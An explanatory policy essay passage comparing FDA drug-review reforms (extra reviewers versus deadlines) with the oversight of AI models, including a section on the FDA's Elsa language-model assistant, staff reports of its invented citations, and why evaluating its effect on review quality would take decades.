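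The evidence is thin for such an important policy. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* observes that the evidence available on the FDA's own policies is too poor to get a drug approved.

### More reviewers or stricter deadlines

Philipson and Carpenter could both be right, because they studied different things. Philipson and colleagues estimated the effect of faster reviews under the Act, which combined extra reviewers with deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues compared only drugs reviewed after the Act, so their safety results concern the deadlines and give no reason to think that hiring reviewers did harm. They accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

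None of these studies shows how much time each part of the Act saved. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In Carpenter's timing model, higher staffing is associated with faster approval even after accounting for deadlines. So extra reviewers alone would probably have shortened the wait, though without deadlines the agency might have spent some of the added staff time on longer reviews.

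A rough calculation suggests that avoiding the rush would have given up little of the time the Act saved. If the FDA had spent two more months on each of the 88 deadline drugs, the delays would have totaled 176 drug-months. If the Act sped up all 314 drugs in the corrected study by 14 months each, it saved about 4,400 drug-months, and the extra review would have used up 4% of that. The loss could have been larger if reviewers had come to expect extensions. Congress could instead have reduced the fees slightly for each week of delay, which would have kept up the pressure without making one particular day so important.

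For a body that reviews AI models, this evidence favours hiring more reviewers over imposing strict deadlines. The consequences of missing a deadline also differ. When the FDA is late, a drug stays off the market, but under the framework that would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, the public would be exposed to a model that nobody had finished checking.

### Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant

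On 2 June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a language model that helps staff read, write and summarise. The agency, which was facing a possible 4% budget cut, said it was already using Elsa in scientific evaluations and reviews of clinical trial plans, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa*. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said tasks that used to take days now took minutes, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA launches “Elsa” AI tool to aid drug approvals*. Even if tasks such as summarising became that much faster, this doesn't show that the FDA decided on any drug sooner.

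From the start, some staff said Elsa was accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers (Al-Faruque, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, 2025). Later in June, officials said they had taken steps to ensure it would not make things up (Regulatory Focus, *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate, unlikely to ever*, 2025).

In July, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. Other employees found it useful for meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. The health department replied that CNN had relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current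 version, Futurism reported. But the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. CNN spoke to six current and former employees, so its report can't show how often Elsa was wrong.

At that time, Elsa also could not open many of the documents reviewers needed, and staff did not have to use it, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025). The FDA has since combined more than 40 data sources and systems into one platform and begun connecting it to a newer version, Elsa 4.0, so staff can search the agency's data without uploading each file. The agency says human experts verify Elsa's inputs, analysis and output, but its announcement of the upgrade gave no figures for accuracy or time saved.

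*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the FDA announced plans in December 2025 to use AI agents in reviews and inspections. The number of AI uses the agency reported had risen by 148% in a year. By July 2026 Makary and Walsh had left, and it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency, though the acting commissioner said AI was still a priority.

Congress gave the FDA more reviewers in 1992, but the agency has introduced Elsa while losing staff. It had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also appears to have paused a programme for especially fast reviews that Makary had started (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Because these changes overlap, we could learn little about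 Elsa's effect from a rise or fall in average review times.

There seems to be no published evidence on whether Elsa makes the FDA's decisions better or worse, and gathering enough safety records to tell will take a long time. Suppose 5% of new drugs normally develop serious safety problems, and careless use of AI doubled that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 430 drugs reviewed with AI and 430 without it. The corrected 2008 study covered 314 drugs over about 13 years. At that pace, collecting data on 860 drugs would take about 36 years, and even at twice the pace it would take 18.

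The FDA could learn Elsa's effects sooner by testing it on randomly chosen review teams. It could also keep its current deadlines and let reviewers use the time Elsa saves to work on labels and advisory committees. This would not shorten official review times, but it would allow more time for steps that the deadlines may have squeezed.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI regulators would face some of the same pressures as the FDA. Companies want quick decisions, delay can deprive people of benefits, and an agency that depends on industry fees has a reason to please the companies paying them. In 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews.

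But a drug is easier to review than an AI model. Its chemical composition stays the same after approval, while AI products keep changing. Companies also have to test a drug on patients before the FDA decides, and there is broad agreement on what a good trial looks like. There is much less agreement on how to test frontier AI. More reviewers would help an AI regulator less if nobody knew which tests to run.

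Companies can also stop selling a drug that turns out to be dangerous. Even if Congress gave an agency the FDA's power to refuse a release, the agency could not recall an AI model whose weights people had already downloaded.

Drug injuries happen to individual patients, so researchers can compare hundreds of drugs and estimate how much harm each policy did. The count is still incomplete, because doctors and companies report only some injuries, and it is often unclear whether a drug caused them. But misuse of an AI system can hurt people who never used it, and the worst accidents might happen only once. An AI regulator that sped up its reviews could go years without a disaster and still not know whether it had become less careful.
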